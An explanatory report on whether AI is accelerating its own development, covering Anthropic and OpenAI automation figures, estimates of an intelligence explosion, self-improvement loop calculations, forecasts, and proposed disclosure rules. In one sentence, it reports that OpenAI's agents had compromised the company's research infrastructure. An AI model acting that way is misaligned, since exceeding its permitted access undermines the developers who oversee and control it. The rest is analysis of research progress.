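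A reader who had read the paper twice objected that nothing in it justified this range. One author conceded that the guesses without a transparent calculation were "particularly untrustworthy", but argued that they still contained some information. For example, asking experts turned up several large improvements beyond the brain, when it might have turned up none. The author added that a 10<sup>10</sup>-fold gain would be larger than any efficiency gain so far in machine learning, and comparable to the entire gain in computing hardware.

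The objection seems right about the size of the range. Experts asked to name possible improvements will usually name some, so a list of improvements is weak evidence of how large they would be. The reasons for believing that the brain isn't optimal are much stronger than the estimates of how far from optimal it is.

Davidson and Houlden treat a tenfold improvement as about one year of recent AI progress, so their range for how far AI could improve beyond the human brain before reaching a limit equals 4 to 10 years of progress at that rate. They estimate about a 60% chance that an intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend directly on the guesses about the limit.

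An explosion would also stop accelerating well before software reached its limit, because *r* would fall along the way. In an invented example, *r* starts at 1.4 and falls by the same amount with each doubling of software quality, reaching zero at the limit. If the limit is 10<sup>4</sup> times the starting level, *r* drops below 1 after software has improved only 14-fold, and if it is 10<sup>10</sup> times the starting level, after about a 700-fold improvement. In the first case, acceleration would end before progress became much faster, while in the second it could continue through the 500-fold improvement in the 17-month path that Chan and colleagues calculated.

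Chips could keep improving after software progress had slowed. Forethought cites an estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. The next barrier would be Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule, and Forethought assumes that each calculation needs about ten of them. Existing chips do around 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per joule, so they could become about three million times as efficient before reaching the limit. But new chips take years to develop and manufacture, so these gains would come too late to keep a software explosion going.

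## What the speed-up inside AI companies shows so far

If AI has already begun to speed up its own development, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on how much of their research AI does. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent work, so they are only indirect evidence that AI is improving faster.

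### A large share of the work and a small speed-up

People often confuse AI's share of the work, the speed of the researchers and the pace of AI progress. In a hypothetical example, a team needs 20 working days to turn an idea into an improvement. It spends 6 days writing code, 4 days choosing what to try and interpreting the results, and 10 days waiting for experiments. AI then does 90% of the coding, which cuts coding time from 6 days to 1.

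| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the code that AI writes | 0% | 90% | |
| Researchers' own work | 10 days | 5 days | Twice as fast |
| Time from idea to improvement | 20 days | 15 days | 1.33 times as fast |

If better software accounts for half of AI progress and extra chips for the other half, AI improves only 1.17 times as fast as before. The team could use its free days to start more projects only if it had enough chips for more experiments.

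### Four-fifths of Anthropic's code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line, and other software generated some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude.

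The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Much of Claude's share may therefore be code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

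In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's own survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

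Faster coding has already moved the delay to other steps. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. AI may relieve some of these constraints. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website.

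People still make most of the decisions about where the research should go, although Claude is improving at that too. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's answer higher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But catching a mistake is easier than making good decisions throughout a project, and in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, the models' answers were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

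Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned good research judgement, because each person could direct more and more work. But by Amdahl's law, if people still had to do 5% of the work at their usual speed, research could become at most 20 times as fast. That would be a dramatic change, but research would stop accelerating as it approached that limit.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

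In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. The table combines the definitions and results that Mint reports for August:

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with little or no help from AI | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction | At least 64% |
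| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI does everything, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use | None |

The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other work records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has a standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If the rater overrated Claude, the figure could be too high in every month, but that would not explain such a large rise unless the rater or the records had also changed.

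The index measures how much Claude does, but not how much the work matters. A task that Claude leads might be one of hundreds of routine tests or the key experiment of the year. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, we can't work out from it how much longer Anthropic would have needed without Claude.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company judged from its own measurements that it had met the goal.

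By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Until June, it had used less agent time than human time. Agents now accounted for about three-quarters of the hours worked, but an hour of agent time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000.

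The agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by type of work.

The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, so better agents may not be the main reason. It expects overall progress to speed up less than these individual measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

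Faster research may not lead to faster releases either. In July, after OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it delayed GPT-6 Astra by restricting work on it, because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning runs OpenAI analysed, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers moved other models onto those chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

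OpenAI also assesses whether its models could contribute dangerously to AI self-improvement, one of the three risk areas in its *Preparedness Framework*. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below "High" in this area. The rating applies only to those models, so it doesn't contradict the announcement two months later.

Google's statement is vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote the company as saying that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas. That could be true whether AI does most of the research or only offers suggestions.

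### From faster staff to faster progress

Even if Anthropic's researchers really were four times as productive, AI progress would not be four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through researcher productivity would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and interprets the model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as implying that they would have to work about eight times as fast.

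The table shows what each view implies if every doubling of researchers' speed raises the pace of progress by the same factor. For Anthropic, it takes ten times the reported fourfold gain.

| Source of the estimate | Researchers' speed needed to double progress | Progress if researchers are twice as fast | Progress if they are four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.14 times as fast | 1.30 times as fast |
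| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.26 times as fast | 1.59 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.35 times as fast | 1.82 times as fast |

These views all imply that a fourfold gain would not have doubled the pace of progress, but they differ greatly on the effect of larger gains. If researchers became ten times as fast, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times by Redwood Research's. The AI Futures figure corresponds to giving labour a third of the weight in research, the same weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending.

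A writer at Redwood Research doubts that the fourfold gain is real, because it would imply much faster progress. Anthropic finds a gain of roughly that size plausible but expects it to affect progress less, so the same survey result can lead to very different forecasts.

A large speed-up could also come before full automation. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the company's argument for overlooking this possibility.

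### Whether AI progress has accelerated

If AI were already speeding up AI progress a lot, independent measures of AI abilities should rise more steeply. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

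Both changes came too early for automated research to be the main cause, because AI was still writing very little of Anthropic's code at the beginning of 2025. Epoch AI points out that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length and greater use of reinforcement learning. People developed those methods, so the acceleration is evidence that a new method can speed up AI progress, but not that AI has begun to do so by itself.

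The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four measures, all three of which depend heavily on programming and mathematics. In those fields, developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately trained their models to do better. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration on WeirdML.

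Time horizons seem to have grown especially fast. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven, but its own examples suggest about 3.2 months. Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later.

The time-horizon measure is now reaching its limit. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, but said this was about as far as its tests could go without new tasks. Either a further acceleration or a slowdown would therefore be hard to detect. Tests of agents on open-ended questions also suggest that longer horizons on software tasks may not bring better research decisions.

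Mythos Preview appeared to be a sudden jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic estimated the change in its models' scores on the capability index. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6, progress sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. This is weak evidence of a new trend, because the estimated speed-up more than doubles when the assumed starting point moves by one model.

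In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought an acceleration might be starting but that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in computing power. If so, the jump would have come more from computing power than from automated research.

### Calculating the strength of the loop

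People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI improving AI. METR found that some writers apply it to any such feedback, while others apply it only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or to AI that improves itself without any human help. People who agree about everything happening at Anthropic can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

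Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's contribution would keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stayed the same. The acceleration doesn't have to last forever, and AI doesn't have to do all of the research.

They estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

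- the returns to research effort, *r*
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms get more efficient

Research effort here includes people, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity, they use Epoch AI's index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, research effort must then also double over those 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

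To estimate the actual increase, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave Anthropic's engineers no clear benefit then and later made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each doubling of efficiency would increase research effort by less than half. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold.

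Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they call the calculation very rough. Staff reported the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The gain also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in staff productivity increases research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

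The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, while keeping growth in research effort at threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Increase in research effort needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point | Strength at 3% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
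| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

With tenfold yearly gains and the full 9%, the loop would already sustain itself. With the more realistic 3%, it falls well short in every row, and three of the four values are close to Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself therefore seems more reliable than any of the individual numbers.

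But the calculation averages over more than a year in which AI's role in research changed completely. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points multiplied staff productivity by only 1.25 and the last 8 multiplied it by 3.2. The total would still be fourfold, but each of the later points would have raised productivity by about 15%. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, the loop would then be roughly at the threshold.

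They do think the loop has been getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies rarely move so many chips to something they consider useless, but they could be spending more for only a small benefit. Chan and colleagues cite the same calculation in judging that the newest systems are probably getting close to the threshold, so their judgement isn't independent support.

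### Acceleration in only some kinds of work

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost to 50.5% of what it was. Efficiency almost doubles, but further gains in the same process barely reduce the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

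They also distinguish between abilities that help AI optimise algorithms and abilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. AI might get better at making training code run faster without improving as quickly at running a business or choosing a research direction. This would fit Epoch AI's finding that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress in these fields could still help elsewhere, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn new work from far fewer examples.

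The calculation leaves out the extra chips companies can buy with the money from better models. Including them would strengthen the loop but also make it depend on construction and politics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Forecasts from the same evidence

In August 2025 METR published a small study that asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) how likely it was that effective training compute would begin to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

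In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. This sounds far more confident, but it is a forecast of whether AI could do the work alone, not of how fast it would do it. An AI could build its successor alone and still take as long as people do, if experiments and training runs set the pace. Clark also made his forecast after a year in which coding agents had improved enormously, and his company is trying to build such a system. OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a goal, not a forecast.

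Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might level off, AI might do most of the work while people choose the direction, or AI might take over its own development completely. The company thinks current evidence points to the second, and considers the first unlikely because progress hasn't slowed in any ability it can measure. But the abilities AI learns fastest may also be the easiest to measure. Anthropic admits that more computing power and data might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher.

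Sceptics looking at the same evidence give more weight to what agents still can't do alone and to the possibility that their gains will run out. Cunningham and colleagues report that returns often diminish quickly when AI optimises algorithms by itself, but they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What companies would have to publish

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the most important missing figures are how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending divides between inputs, and how many technical advances come from AI. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows why growth rates alone are not enough. It could mean that coding agents went from 0.01% of research computing power to 1%, which would still be a minor expense, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have transformed the company.

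The companies' staff numbers have a similar problem, because they don't separate researchers from engineers or salespeople. Cunningham and colleagues would like a breakdown by role and seniority, and figures for the computing power used to train models since 2024. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. Unlike a survey, the trial would not depend on people guessing what they would have achieved without that model.

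Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard indicators. Some, such as how much experiments, data and human work slow research down, would help predict an explosion. Others would help detect its start, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast efficiency improves. Companies would also report how they supervise their AI researchers, how much they rely on them for important decisions, and what goes wrong. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that a company uses for its own research or don't specify which figures it must provide.

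Letting outsiders examine a company's data solves only part of the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential information but kept the right to remove it from the published report. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle the matter. Reporting confidentially to governments and independent auditors, as Chan and colleagues propose, would at least let more than one group examine the same evidence without giving it to competitors.
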